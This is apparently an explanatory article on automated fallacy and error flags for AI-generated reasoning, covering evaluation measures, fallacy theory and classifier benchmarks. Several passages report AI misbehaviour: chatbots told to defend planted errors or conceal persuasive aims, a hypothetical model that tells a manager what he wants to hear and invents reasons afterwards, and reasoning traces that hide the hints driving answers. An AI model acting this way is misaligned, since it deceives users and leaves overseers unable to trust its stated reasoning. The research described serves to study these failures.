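# Automated fallacy and error flags on AI-generated reasoning

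## What error flags on AI reasoning are

An error flag is a mark that software attaches to part of a text to show that it is or may be wrong. Spell-checkers, for example, flag misspelt words. In text from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, flags can mark bad reasoning, such as a faulty argument or a number that differs from its source. The program that places the flags, called the checker, may be a small classifier, a second LLM, or the LLM that wrote the text, reviewing its own work.

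Flags on reasoning come in three kinds. A fallacy flag signals that an argument contains a named fallacy, which is roughly a pattern of argument that looks better than it is. An unsupported-step flag signals that a step does not follow from the premises given for it, whether or not the step is true. A fact-check warning signals that a factual claim is false, disputed or without evidence.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. An AI system writes a memo that urges a hospital to adopt a new blood test for a heart condition:

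1. A qualified cardiologist recommends the test.
2. A trial of the test enrolled 400 patients.
3. The test detects 90% of cases, so a patient with a positive result has a 90% chance of having the disease.
4. Therefore the hospital should adopt the test.

Step 1 is sound because a cardiologist is the right person to ask about a heart test, but it is worded like an appeal to authority, and a careless checker will mistake it for one. Step 2 is a factual error, because the trial report gives 40 patients. A checker can't detect this error from the memo alone.

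Step 3 starts from a correct figure and draws a conclusion that does not follow. Suppose 1,000 patients take the test and 10 of them have the disease. The test detects 9 of the 10. If it is also positive for 9% of the 990 healthy patients, or about 89 people, then only 9 of the roughly 98 patients who test positive have the disease, which is about 9%. A patient's chance of disease after a positive result depends on how common the disease is and how often healthy people test positive, as well as on the detection rate.

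### From text to flag

All three kinds of flag come out of the same chain of operations, and each link can spoil the result.

First the software splits the text into parts. The sentence in step 3 contains both a detection rate and an inference from it. A checker that treats the sentence as one unit has to pass or flag both together. If the software splits it at "so", the checker can pass the detection rate and flag the inference. But if the software splits the text too finely, the checker may get "it detects 90% of cases" without the name of the test, and it can do little with that.

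The checker then examines each part, and each of the three kinds does this in a different way. A fallacy checker compares the argument with known bad patterns and may need only the memo. A step checker takes the premises as given and tests whether the conclusion follows from them, so it will not flag the figure of 400 patients. A fact checker needs outside material, which here is the trial report. It can use the report to catch step 2, but it may well pass step 3, because the only figure it can look up there is correct.

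The output is often a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Suppose the checker gives step 1 a 0.55 for likely error, step 2 a 0.40 and step 3 a 0.70 (again invented numbers). A threshold of 0.50 flags steps 1 and 3. Raising it to 0.60 removes the false flag on the cardiologist in step 1 and keeps the flag on step 3, but still misses the wrong patient count in step 2. Catching that error requires a threshold of 0.40 or lower, which also flags step 1, so no threshold gets all three steps right. When an LLM gives its verdict in words without a score, its instructions set the threshold, for instance by telling it to flag "any possible problem" or "clear errors only".

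The flag then appears as an underline, a colour or a note in the margin, with or without a reason. "Possible appeal to authority" means something very different from "false". *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews research indicating that the wording, placement and visual form of labels for AI content all change how people interpret them.

Finally, the reader has to draw a conclusion that the software cannot draw for them. If step 3 carries a flag, the reader must decide whether the recommendation in step 4 still stands. They may also take the absence of a flag on step 2 as a sign that the patient count is fine, a spillover that researchers call the implied truth effect.

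### Right flags, false alarms and misses

A checker can raise a false alarm, which is a flag on something that is not wrong, like a fallacy flag on the cardiologist, or it can miss an error, like the 400 patients at a threshold of 0.50. The usual measures of a checker all come from counting false alarms and misses. The table gives invented counts for a checker that has read 100 steps, of which 20 are wrong.

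| | Step is wrong | Step is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 16 right flags | 8 false alarms | 24 |
| No flag | 4 misses | 72 correctly left alone | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 16 of 24, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of errors that get a flag: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of sound steps that get a flag: 8 of 80, or 10%.
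- The base rate is the share of steps that are wrong before any checking: 20 of 100, or 20%.

These numbers are easy to mix up because they have different denominators. The checker flagged only a tenth of the sound steps, yet a third of its flags are false alarms. The memo's third step contains this confusion, since it presents the blood test's 90% recall as its precision. Accuracy, the share of all steps that the checker judged correctly, can also mislead. It is 88% in the table, but a checker that never flagged anything would score 80%.

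Filling in the table also requires knowing which steps are wrong. The patient count can be checked against the trial report. Whether an appeal to an expert is legitimate is easier to dispute, so the measured precision of a fallacy flag depends partly on whose judgement the researchers used as the standard.

### Why flags are wanted

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% reported checking AI output at least sometimes. About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, but Kelley and colleagues point out that this fails when the output contains only errors that are hard to spot.

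In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 77 participants did three tasks with a GPT-4 chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. The researchers had told the chatbot to stick to its errors if anyone objected. In one task, participants ranked items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, with and without the chatbot, which offered a deliberately wrong ranking. In another, they summarised a 700-word article on sneezing, and the chatbot's version had 11 small alterations, such as replacing the particulates that a sneeze flushes out with cells. For the remaining task, a trip to Copenhagen, the chatbot supplied 20 checkable falsehoods, such as wrong admission prices.

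Participants did worse on the quiz with the chatbot than without it, as their rankings were further from the experts' ranking. The other two tasks had no such comparison. For those, the researchers counted how many planted errors remained in the finished work, and they report the spread of scores rather than one overall acceptance rate. Activity logs from the trip task show that the most reliant users pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while the least reliant pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result.

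One group of nine participants in the quiz is especially relevant to flags. They paused, apparently in doubt, but raised their doubts with the same chatbot that had made the error, and it persuaded them. One wrote, "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me."

This was probably a hard test, because participants had 15 minutes per task and were told to use the chatbot, and a real model will sometimes back down when a user objects. The study also contained no flags, so it shows a need but not that flags meet it. Liu and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, something close to a flag. Their software would highlight names and numbers as the user pastes them, fetch evidence and attach a confidence score. On the memo, it would at least draw attention to "400". *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) similarly suggests that automated detectors of inconsistency and fabricated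 references may help to surface errors that people overlook.

People don't necessarily learn from experience whether to trust an AI assistant. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with LLMs that always argued for the right answer, always for the wrong one, or for each half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, against 38% for the one that was always right, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. A hospital manager reading an AI-generated memo also lacks that feedback. An error flag is meant to provide some, but it is useful only if it is right often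 enough.

### Labels that state origin

An "AI-generated" label differs from an error flag because it identifies a text's origin. The hospital memo would carry one such label for all four steps, including the sound one, and the label would still be correct if the memo contained no mistakes. These labels get more public attention than error flags because governments are writing disclosure into law. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, applicable since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers must ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI system.

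Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that such labels barely change how persuasive a message is and have small, uneven effects on credibility. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) showed 1,601 Americans a policy message with an AI label, a human-expert label or no label. The messages, generated with GPT-4o in 2024, moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that or to judgements of accuracy. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found the same with a live chatbot and 1,500 British adults, whose opinions shifted by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with one. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a study of 2,610 people, the effects of a basic AI disclosure were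 also indistinguishable from those of no label. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found that labels lowered perceived accuracy among 3,861 British adults, but only by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, and did not change support for the policy in the article. In China, *Visible sources and invisible risks* (Lin and Zhang) asked 433 people to rate science posts and found that a red notice of AI origin lowered the credibility of correct posts but raised that of false ones.

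Rauchfleisch and Jungherr plausibly suggest that their label had no effect because 98 to 99% of participants in every group, labelled or not, knew they had talked to an AI. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its persuasive aim, and the shift in that group fell to 6.3 points. Information that participants lacked changed the outcome, and a correct flag on "400 patients" would also give readers information they lacked. The weak record of origin labels is therefore not a good reason to expect error flags to fail, though it is not evidence that they work either.

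### The written steps and the process behind them

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before giving an answer. A checker examines that trace or the finished argument. It has no access to the computation that produced the answer, which can differ from the reasoning in the text.

Experts rank a box of matches last of the 15 items in the moon survival quiz. Liu and colleagues planted an error by moving the matches to third place by hand, then had the chatbot supply reasons, for example that matches are crucial because oxygen is limited. A flag on that sentence would be correct, since matches need oxygen to burn, but the sentence was not the reason matches were ranked third.

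Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful when it reflects what drove the model's answer. A trace can be unfaithful even when nobody has rigged the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these percentages should not be assumed to apply to current systems.

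The model that wrote the hospital memo may have recommended the test because the request showed that the writer wanted a yes, and added the cardiologist, the trial and the 90% afterwards. In that case, correcting 400 to 40 would not change its recommendation, and a memo with no flags could still come from an untrustworthy process. The flags are still useful to a manager who only needs to know whether the stated reasons support buying the test, but an engineer who wants to know why the model recommended it will learn much less from them.

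## What makes an argument a fallacy

A fallacy flag concerns the link between a reason and a conclusion. If a hospital memo argues for adopting a test because a cardiologist recommended it, a checker might flag the argument as an appeal to authority. The flag means that her recommendation is a poor reason to adopt the test, and that this kind of weakness is common enough to have a name. It doesn't mean that she never recommended the test or that the test is bad. The checker can also correctly detect a weak argument but label it as the wrong fallacy.

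*Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?* defends the concept of a fallacy, which it defines as a mistake in reasoning that occurs with some frequency in real arguments and is characteristically deceptive. A checker therefore does not need a separate flag for a mistake that hardly anyone makes or one that fools nobody. Philosophers have done most of the work on which arguments meet this definition, using examples of people arguing with each other, so applying that work to AI-generated text extends it beyond the cases they studied.

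### Faults of form and faults of context

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, formal fallacies are those that people can readily recognise as invalid logical forms. Take this argument about the blood test: if a patient has the disease, the test is positive; this patient's test is positive; so this patient has the disease. Its form, "if P then Q; Q; therefore P", is called affirming the consequent. It is invalid whatever P and Q stand for, because Q may have another cause, such as a false positive in this example. A program can detect this fallacy without any medical knowledge.

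Even so, an invalid form does not always make a bad argument. Hinton and Wagemans (2025), in *Two-Tier Fallacy Theory*, discuss an example that goes back to Aristotle, in which someone sees wet ground outside and concludes that it has rained. This too affirms the consequent, but it is a sensible guess. An invalid form means only that the premises do not guarantee the conclusion, which is also true of most everyday arguments.

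An informal fallacy has a fault that cannot be detected from the argument's form alone. For example, "A cardiologist recommends the test, so it is a good test" has the same form as "A talk-show host recommends the test, so it is a good test". A checker has to know something about cardiologists and talk-show hosts to tell the two arguments apart.

### Schemes and critical questions

The most widely used account of that difference comes from the philosopher Douglas Walton. *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments Than They Are* (Walton, 2010) starts from argumentation schemes, which are reusable patterns of everyday inference. In the scheme for expert opinion, an expert in a subject asserts a claim within that subject, and we conclude that the claim is true. The scheme is defeasible, meaning that its conclusion is provisional and new information can overturn it.

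Each scheme comes with critical questions, which are checks that an argument of that pattern must pass. The table applies the six questions for expert opinion to the cardiologist and then to a talk-show host with no medical training, who both claim that the test is medically useful.

| Critical question | Cardiologist | Talk-show host |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is the source as an expert? | Qualified | Not an expert: fails |
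| Field: does the claim fall in the source's field? | Yes, it is a heart test | No relevant field |
| Opinion: what did the source assert that implies the claim? | Recommended the test | Recommended the test |
| Trustworthiness: is the source personally reliable? | Nothing known against her | Nothing known against the host |
| Consistency: do other experts agree? | Memo gives no other opinions | Memo gives no other opinions |
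| Backup evidence: does the assertion rest on evidence? | Perhaps the trial, but the memo does not say so | Unknown |

The host's argument is a fallacious appeal to authority because the host lacks the relevant expertise. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) make the same contrast between a climatologist and a talk-show host in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*. In their terms, the cardiologist's recommendation is a scheme-matched valid argument, meaning it uses the same scheme as the fallacy but passes the critical questions.

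The table also shows how much the memo leaves out about the cardiologist. Walton handles such gaps by dividing the burden of proof. Asking about the source's expertise, field, opinion or evidence is enough to suspend the argument until its author answers, but a critic who doubts the source's honesty or thinks other experts disagree has to bring evidence. So it doesn't count against the memo that it omits whether the cardiologist owns shares in the manufacturer. The memo's author should be able to answer "What is her recommendation based on?", but her recommendation remains a good reason unless someone asks a question like this and gets no reply.

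A checker can recognise the scheme from the memo alone, but it often needs other material to answer the questions. For example, "qualified" is the memo's own description, and the checker would need another source to confirm it. The answers also depend on the claim. If the claim is that the hospital should buy the test, cost matters, and a cardiologist may have no expertise in hospital budgets.

Walton's hypothetical example of a film star who vouches for a skin cream bears on which kind of flag to use. If the argument presents her as an expert and she is not one, it has a false premise, and he finds it hard to call that a fallacy. If she is an expert in some other field, the argument fails because of an unstated assumption, which is a better candidate for a fallacy. By the same reasoning, a memo needs a fact-check warning if it calls the talk-show host "a leading heart specialist", and a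 fallacy flag if it accurately calls him a talk-show host but leaves the reader to assume that his opinion counts.

### Why fallacies look better than they are

According to Walton, people fall for fallacies because they resemble shortcuts that usually work. "If it is an expert opinion, defer to it" is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that people apply without much thought. He calls the inference behind it, "an expert says A, therefore A," a parascheme. It leaves out the assumptions and exceptions that someone using the full scheme would consider. Deferring in this way serves people well with cardiologists, but it can also lead them to believe the talk-show host.

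Walton doesn't think shortcuts are bad in themselves. He cites a simple decision rule that uses blood pressure, age and heart rate to sort heart-attack patients into high and low risk. Its proponents found it more accurate than some more complex statistical methods. A fallacy occurs when the shortcut skips a condition that does not hold in the case at hand.

He considers another misuse of expert opinion more serious. Someone cites a doctor, then answers a listener's reasonable question with "Well, you're not an expert." Even if the doctor is excellent and the conclusion is correct, the speaker is wrong to treat the argument as beyond question. This fault appears only in the exchange, so a checker will not find it in a finished memo, but it might find it in a chat where a user objects and the chatbot invokes authority instead of addressing the objection.

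Walton lists twelve major fallacies that he thinks schemes can help to analyse, including ad hominem (attacking the person), slippery slope and false analogy. Others, such as equivocation and begging the question, do not appear to fit specific schemes, so a checker built on critical questions would need another way to find them.

### The fallacy fork

In *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015) argue that attempts to define fallacies face a dilemma, which they call the fallacy fork. A strict definition covers clearly bad arguments that almost nobody makes, while a definition loose enough to fit real arguments also covers many reasonable ones.

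Post hoc ergo propter hoc is the inference that one event caused another because it came first. Suppose someone takes a homeopathic pill for a cold and feels better three days later. On a strict reading, they conclude that the pill must have worked because recovery followed it. That is invalid, but Boudry and colleagues doubt that even committed homeopaths argue this way. On a looser reading, the sequence only makes it plausible that the pill worked. The same pattern of inference is sensible when someone eats a wild mushroom, feels sick a few hours later and blames the mushroom. The two cases differ because of background knowledge that isn't in the definition of the fallacy: mushrooms can contain toxins, homeopathic dilutions have no plausible way of working, and colds clear up anyway.

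They find the same problem with ad hominem arguments. A court may reasonably hear that a witness shares an interest with the defendant, because people with a stake in a case tend to be biased. Inferring that the witness must be lying would be a clear fallacy, but lawyers rarely claim that much. Speakers often only hint at a conclusion, so someone who mentions in passing that an opponent is on a drug company's payroll can later deny having made an argument.

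The strict version of the memo's argument would be "Cardiologists are never wrong, a cardiologist recommends the test, so the test is good". An AI system is unlikely to write that. Step 1 uses the looser version, which is a good reason there. Boudry has since made the case to a general audience in *Why Fallacies Don’t Exist (except in textbooks)*, where he calls himself a "fallacy apostate".

Boudry and colleagues support their empirical claim that real arguments rarely contain clear fallacies with well-chosen examples, not a count. For CoCoLoFa, a fallacy dataset from 2024, crowd workers wrote comments, many under instructions to commit a particular fallacy. Singh and colleagues report that experts judged 12 of 237 comments to be "fallacy-like but valid". So people can mostly write fallacies on request, which suggests that some arguments do fit the concept, but these comments are weak evidence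 of how often people commit fallacies unprompted.

### Strength as a matter of degree

Psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford made a similar criticism and offered a replacement. In *A bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) showed that arguments from ignorance, circular arguments and slippery slopes each have the same structure as arguments that people widely accept, so the problem with the textbook examples is their content. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) had already concluded that textbook arguments from ignorance are weak rather than unsound. In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) proposed a general theory of how an argument's strength depends on its content.

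On a Bayesian account, a reason supports a conclusion to the extent that it is more likely to be found if the conclusion is true than if it is false. The listener combines this support with how probable the conclusion seemed beforehand. For example, suppose the memo adds an appeal to ignorance, "Nobody has reported that blood thinners distort the test, so they do not." The manager initially puts the chance of distortion at 20%, and we assume that nobody will report a problem if blood thinners do not distort the test.

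If researchers have run a large study of patients on blood thinners that would have caught a distortion 95% of the time, then a real distortion would have gone unreported only 5% of the time. The chance that there is one, given that nobody has reported it, is

0.20 × 0.05 / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 1.2%.

If the only evidence is the trial of 40 patients, few of whom took blood thinners, the chance of catching a distortion might be 10%. Repeating the calculation with 0.90 in place of 0.05 leaves the risk at about 18.4%, only slightly below the starting figure. The same sentence in the memo is therefore a strong argument after the large study but nearly worthless after the small trial.

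Walton reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. His scheme for the argument from ignorance includes the premise that if the claim were true, people would know it, and one of its critical questions is how thoroughly people have searched for evidence. Boudry and colleagues use the idea to distinguish two arguments based on missing evidence. Satanic cults that killed babies should have left bodies or reports of missing infants, so the absence of both counts against the stories about them. Gaps in the fossil record are weak evidence against evolution because fossils form only in rare conditions.

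The Bayesian account explains differences that a fallacy label hides, but someone still has to choose the point between 1.2% and 18.4% at which the argument becomes bad enough to flag. The right point depends on what is at stake. Boudry and colleagues note, for example, that it can be rational to avoid a type of mushroom on flimsy evidence that it is poisonous. A checker often has no information about the decision the reader faces. It also needs estimates like the 20% and the 95%, which people in real disputes disagree about as much as they disagree about the conclusion.

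### Can a yes-or-no flag survive?

Defenders of fallacy theory concede much to its critics. Walton (2011), in *Defeasible reasoning and informal fallacies*, accepts that some traditional fallacies are reasonable arguments in a properly conducted dialogue, and sets out conditions for judging when they are not. Aikin (2016), in *A Modest Defense of Fallacy Theory*, agrees with the critics that very few real arguments look like the textbook examples. He compares "fallacy" to "negligence", a word that is useful even though it covers many kinds of conduct and has unclear boundaries. Aikin thinks that charging someone with a fallacy opens a discussion. If the charge is plausible, the person who made the argument must clarify it or produce evidence, and may be able to do so.

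Some writers use "ad hominem" for any argument about a person, others only for unfair ones. Hinton and Wagemans attribute this disagreement to the names of fallacies, which both describe an argument and condemn it. They propose identifying the type of argument in neutral terms first, and only then judging whether it is acceptable. Even identifying the type is hard. The standard handbook of argument schemes, which Walton wrote with two colleagues in 2008, lists 11 sub-types of the appeal to popular opinion but, according to Hinton and Wagemans, gives no procedure for assigning an argument to a scheme. Analysts may therefore pick whichever scheme fits the fault they already suspect.

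These replies justify a yes-or-no flag only where a critical question has a clear answer and a bad answer defeats the argument, as with the talk-show host. Elsewhere they support asking a question instead. "This relies on the source's expertise. Is she qualified in cardiology?" does little harm beside step 1, because the manager can answer it and move on. "Fallacy: appeal to authority" in the same place encourages the manager to discount a good reason. Hinton and Wagemans similarly object that labeling an argument a fallacy tends to dismiss it altogether when the flaw may only weaken it, and doesn't explain what went wrong or how to fix it.

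Boudry and colleagues end up close to Aikin in practice. They too would use fallacy theory to ask what would have to be true for an argument to work, but they would drop the word "fallacy", which they think mostly serves to intimidate. A checker that raised such questions would still need a way to pick out which appeals to experts are worth querying. People take so much of what they know on others' word that querying every such appeal would cover a long memo in notes.

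### Bad arguments for true conclusions

A fallacious argument can have a true conclusion. Boudry and colleagues borrow an example from Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*, in which Yossarian points out that a paranoid person may really have enemies. The paranoia is a reason not to take the person's word that they are being persecuted, but it does not show that the claim is false.

Suppose the talk-show host would recommend any test whose maker paid him. His recommendation is then equally likely whether or not the test is useful, so by Bayes' rule it shouldn't change the manager's estimate. If the manager thought the test had a 50% chance of being useful before hearing the endorsement, he should still think so after it is correctly flagged. Lowering the estimate to 10% because the argument was bad would be another error.

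Step 3 of the memo is a less obvious case, because its reasoning is wrong but the hospital might still be right to adopt the test. The 90% figure for a positive result was wrong. However, of the 1,000 patients in that example, 902 test negative, and only one of them has the disease. A negative result cuts the risk from 1% to about 0.1%, so the test may be well worth having to rule the disease out.

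A bad argument counts against its conclusion only when its author would probably have found a better one if it existed. If the manufacturer's sales team, which has every reason to find good evidence, offers nothing better than a celebrity endorsement, the manager may suspect that nothing better exists. This inference is itself an argument from ignorance, and its strength depends on how hard the author looked. A chatbot that wrote the memo in a few seconds may not have looked at all, so its weak arguments are poor evidence that no strong ones exist.

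### How far annotators agree

Researchers need people to label arguments before they can measure whether a checker is right. Singh and colleagues are mainly concerned that classifiers recognise schemes without judging their use. They tested how well two annotators agreed when sorting 183 items into three groups: valid arguments that matched a scheme, other genuine arguments, and text that was not an argument. The items came from four datasets, which had marked them as containing no fallacy. MAFALDA, a benchmark that Helwe and colleagues published in 2024, supplied 63 of them, and the rest came from CoCoLoFa, Argotario and a dataset of Reddit threads.

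The two annotators agreed on 86.3% of items. Their kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.74, or about three-quarters of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Most of that agreement came from the easier groups. On scheme-matched valid arguments, specific agreement was only 0.50, meaning that when one annotator put an item in that group, the other did so about half the time. This figure rests on a handful of cases, since the annotators settled on just 3 such items out of 183 after discussion, but a separate search gave a similar result. The same annotators confirmed 10 of 25 hand-picked candidates for the group.

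These figures come from text already marked as free of fallacies in the datasets, so they do not show how often people agree on which fallacy an argument contains. People are likely to disagree about that too, partly because the categories overlap, which Aikin notes makes some bad arguments hard to classify. Theorists also disagree about what counts as a fallacy. Hinton and Wagemans give the example of avoiding the burden of proof. Under Walton's theory, this can be reasonable in some legal settings. Pragma-dialectics, a rival theory that treats fallacies as breaches of the rules for resolving a disagreement, always classes it as a fallacy. Annotators trained on different theories would therefore label the same sentence differently without making a mistake.

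A "correct" label in a dataset is therefore the verdict of particular people using particular definitions. With specific agreement of 0.50, a checker that exactly reproduced one annotator's judgements on scheme-matched valid arguments would score 0.50 against the other's on the usual combined measure of precision and recall. A low score would point to a bad checker in cases like the talk-show host, where hardly anyone would dispute the label, but for an appeal to a cardiologist who may or may not know about hospital budgets, it might only mean that the checker matched the other annotator.

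## How reliable fallacy classifiers are

A fallacy checker must decide whether an argument contains a fallacy (detection) and name the fallacy (classification). For the hospital memo, correct detection means flagging the recommendation when it comes from a talk-show host but not when it comes from the cardiologist. Correct classification means calling the host's version an appeal to authority rather than, say, a hasty generalisation, which draws a broad conclusion from too few cases. Detection matters more for error flags, because a misnamed flag still points readers to a bad argument, while a false flag gives them a reason to discard a sound one. However, most published scores measure classification or mix the two.

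### What the datasets contain

Researchers score a fallacy classifier by running it on arguments that people have already labelled. LOGIC, a dataset from 2022, holds 2,449 short examples of 13 fallacy types. In *Beyond Logical Forms*, Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino (2026) trace these examples to teaching sites such as study.com, and this origin explains their simple wording. Argotario (2017) comes from an educational game and covers five types. Experts annotated MAFALDA (2024), which distinguishes 23. For CoCoLoFa, which covers eight, crowd workers wrote comments on news articles with an LLM's help. Another dataset, from 2021, consists of Reddit comments in which annotators marked the fallacious passages.

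The LOGIC dataset contains no sound arguments, so researchers cannot use it to measure false alarms. A checker that called every argument a fallacy would make no detection errors on it.

The other datasets do have a class called "valid" or "none", but Singh and colleagues describe it as leftover material, either what crowd workers wrote when told not to commit a fallacy or what a forum thread contained besides fallacies. Their two annotators found only 3 scheme-matched valid arguments among 183 such items. In the Argotario sample, 39 of 60 items were not arguments at all, and in MAFALDA 33 of 63 were not. CoCoLoFa did better. Of its 30 sampled items, 28 were genuine arguments, though they used patterns that none of its eight fallacies share, and one was an argument that did share a pattern. A checker can distinguish a stray question from a slippery slope without being able to judge reasoning,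 so a low false-positive rate on such a class is easy to get.

### The methods and their scores

The method that takes the least computing is to fine-tune an encoder, a small language model that turns text into numbers. Fine-tuning adjusts the encoder on labelled examples until those numbers predict the label. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned an encoder called ModernBERT-base on CoCoLoFa. It chose correctly among eight fallacies and "none" for 81.4% of the comments in a development set. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 39.7%. They also used that set to pick the best version of the model, so the 81.4% is slightly too high. On the Reddit comments, whose labels are noisier, the same method scored 60.4%, against 49.0% for always giving the most common answer.

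Larger language models can classify fallacies from a prompt, without training for the task. Papadopulos and colleagues gave six of them the names of LOGIC's 13 classes and asked which one fitted each of 299 test examples. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were right 62.7% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 55.8%. Adding definitions of the fallacies hardly helped. It raised accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points and lowered it by a fraction of a point for two of the models.

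Their own method, from June 2026, adds patterns extracted from training examples to the model's prompt. Llama 3.3 70B first writes an explanation of why each training example commits its fallacy. Then o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, condenses all the examples and explanations for a class into three to six patterns, keeping function words and replacing the content with placeholders. One pattern for the class that includes shifting the burden of proof is "Asserting P is true because it has not been disproven." With these patterns, GPT-4o's score rose from 62.7% to 73.5%. The best result, 74.2%, came from o4-mini when the prompt also included the most similar training example from each class, with its explanation.

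The gains shrank on other text. Patterns from LOGIC raised o4-mini's score from 82.8% to 84.7% on 105 Reddit comments, a difference of about two comments. On US presidential debates, they lowered its score from 67.3% to 65.5%, while giving the model a similar labelled example from each class raised it to 81.7%. The 81.7% may be partly due to the debate set, where 62.5% of test items belong to one class, emotional language.

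Rule-guided prompting gives the model a checklist instead of definitions. In *Follow My Lead*, Wang, Bansal and colleagues (2025) rewrote the descriptions of 232 fallacies as yes-or-no questions, each paired with the answer expected for a true instance. The model works through the questions and picks the fallacy whose answers all match. It then consults a map of easily confused fallacies, such as quoting someone out of context and changing a sentence's meaning by stressing a different word. The researchers report improvements of 20.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, 8.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.4% for GPT-4o over a prompt with plain definitions. In the earlier study that supplied the 232 types, the best model averaged only about 34% accuracy.

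Those gains are hard to generalise. Wang and colleagues drew the map from the mistakes that models made in the baseline run, then tested it on the same statements, so part of the improvement may be specific to those statements. The test also used only one textbook example of each fallacy. The checklist might well reduce false alarms, since it makes the model look for each defining feature, but the test couldn't show this because it included no sound statements.

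A pipeline built on critical questions comes closest to the theory of fallacies. *An Explainable Framework for Misinformation Identification via Critical Question Answering* (Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence, 2025) proposes one with two parts. The first identifies the argument's scheme, and the second answers the critical questions for that scheme with yes or no. A bad answer marks the argument as potential misinformation and also serves as the explanation. The design assumes that another system has already fetched any outside information the questions require.

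The pipeline's worked example is an argument that gun owners should need training and a background check because drivers need a licence. The pipeline classifies this as an analogy, which triggers the question of whether the two cases differ in ways that weaken it. The answer is yes, so the pipeline flags the argument. The flag is doubtful because any two cases differ, and a supporter of background checks could say that guns are more dangerous than cars, which strengthens the case for a licence. Answering the question takes hard judgement, but a reader can at least see the answer and disagree.

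Human answers to critical questions are also uncertain. To train the pipeline, Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence had an OpenAI model write 4,000 arguments across 20 schemes, and experts kept the 3,566 that followed their scheme, topic and stance. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.65 on that check but 0.42 on the answers to the critical questions, even though the researchers counted "possibly yes" and "yes" as the same answer.

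| Method | Model | Test set | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoder | ModernBERT-base | CoCoLoFa, 8 types and "none" | 81.4% | Singh and colleagues, September 2026 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | ModernBERT-base | Reddit, 8 types and "none" | 60.4% | Singh and colleagues, September 2026 |
| Prompt with class names | GPT-4o | LOGIC, 13 classes | 62.7% | Papadopulos and colleagues, June 2026 |
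| Prompt with extracted patterns | GPT-4o | LOGIC, 13 classes | 73.5% | Papadopulos and colleagues, June 2026 |
| Patterns, similar examples and explanations | o4-mini | LOGIC, 13 classes | 74.2% | Papadopulos and colleagues, June 2026 |
| Prompt with extracted patterns | o4-mini | Reddit, 8 classes including "no fallacy" | 84.7% | Papadopulos and colleagues, June 2026 |

Rows with different test sets are not comparable. The number of classes alone makes a large difference. With patterns in the prompt, o4-mini scored 72.2% on all of LOGIC but 89.1% when Papadopulos and colleagues kept only the classes that also occur in the Reddit data.

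Some of the errors are also arguable. In one LOGIC example, a doctor defends a drug for acute pancreatitis by saying it has been standard practice in the department for years, with satisfactory results. The dataset labels this irrelevant authority. When asked for the five closest patterns, o4-mini ranked an appeal to popularity first and irrelevant authority second, which is not a serious error. In that test, its first choice matched the dataset's label 66.7% of the time, and one of its first two choices did 75.1% of the time. A reader might question whether the doctor's argument is a fallacy at all, but LOGIC doesn't let the model answer that it isn't one.

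Detecting fallacies looks harder than classifying them where researchers have scored the two separately. Mancini, Ruggeri and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification*, ran a competition on US presidential debates, with 18,925 items for detection and 3,388 for sorting fallacies into six types. The best text-only F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, were 0.34 for detection and 0.49 for classification.

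### Recognising a scheme without judging its use

Singh and colleagues tested their ModernBERT classifier on CoCoLoFa as published. When it got a fallacious comment wrong, it missed the fallacy 76.9% of the time, labeling the comment "none", and picked the wrong fallacy in the rest. So it was fairly good at naming fallacies once it had detected them.

To measure false alarms properly, they then created the sound arguments that the datasets lack. For each fallacious comment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two sound arguments on the same topic, with about the same length and the same casual style. The matched argument uses the same scheme as the fallacy but passes the critical question that the fallacy fails, while the wrong-scheme argument uses a different scheme. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, removed arguments that didn't follow the instructions, which left 655 matched and 738 wrong-scheme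 arguments.
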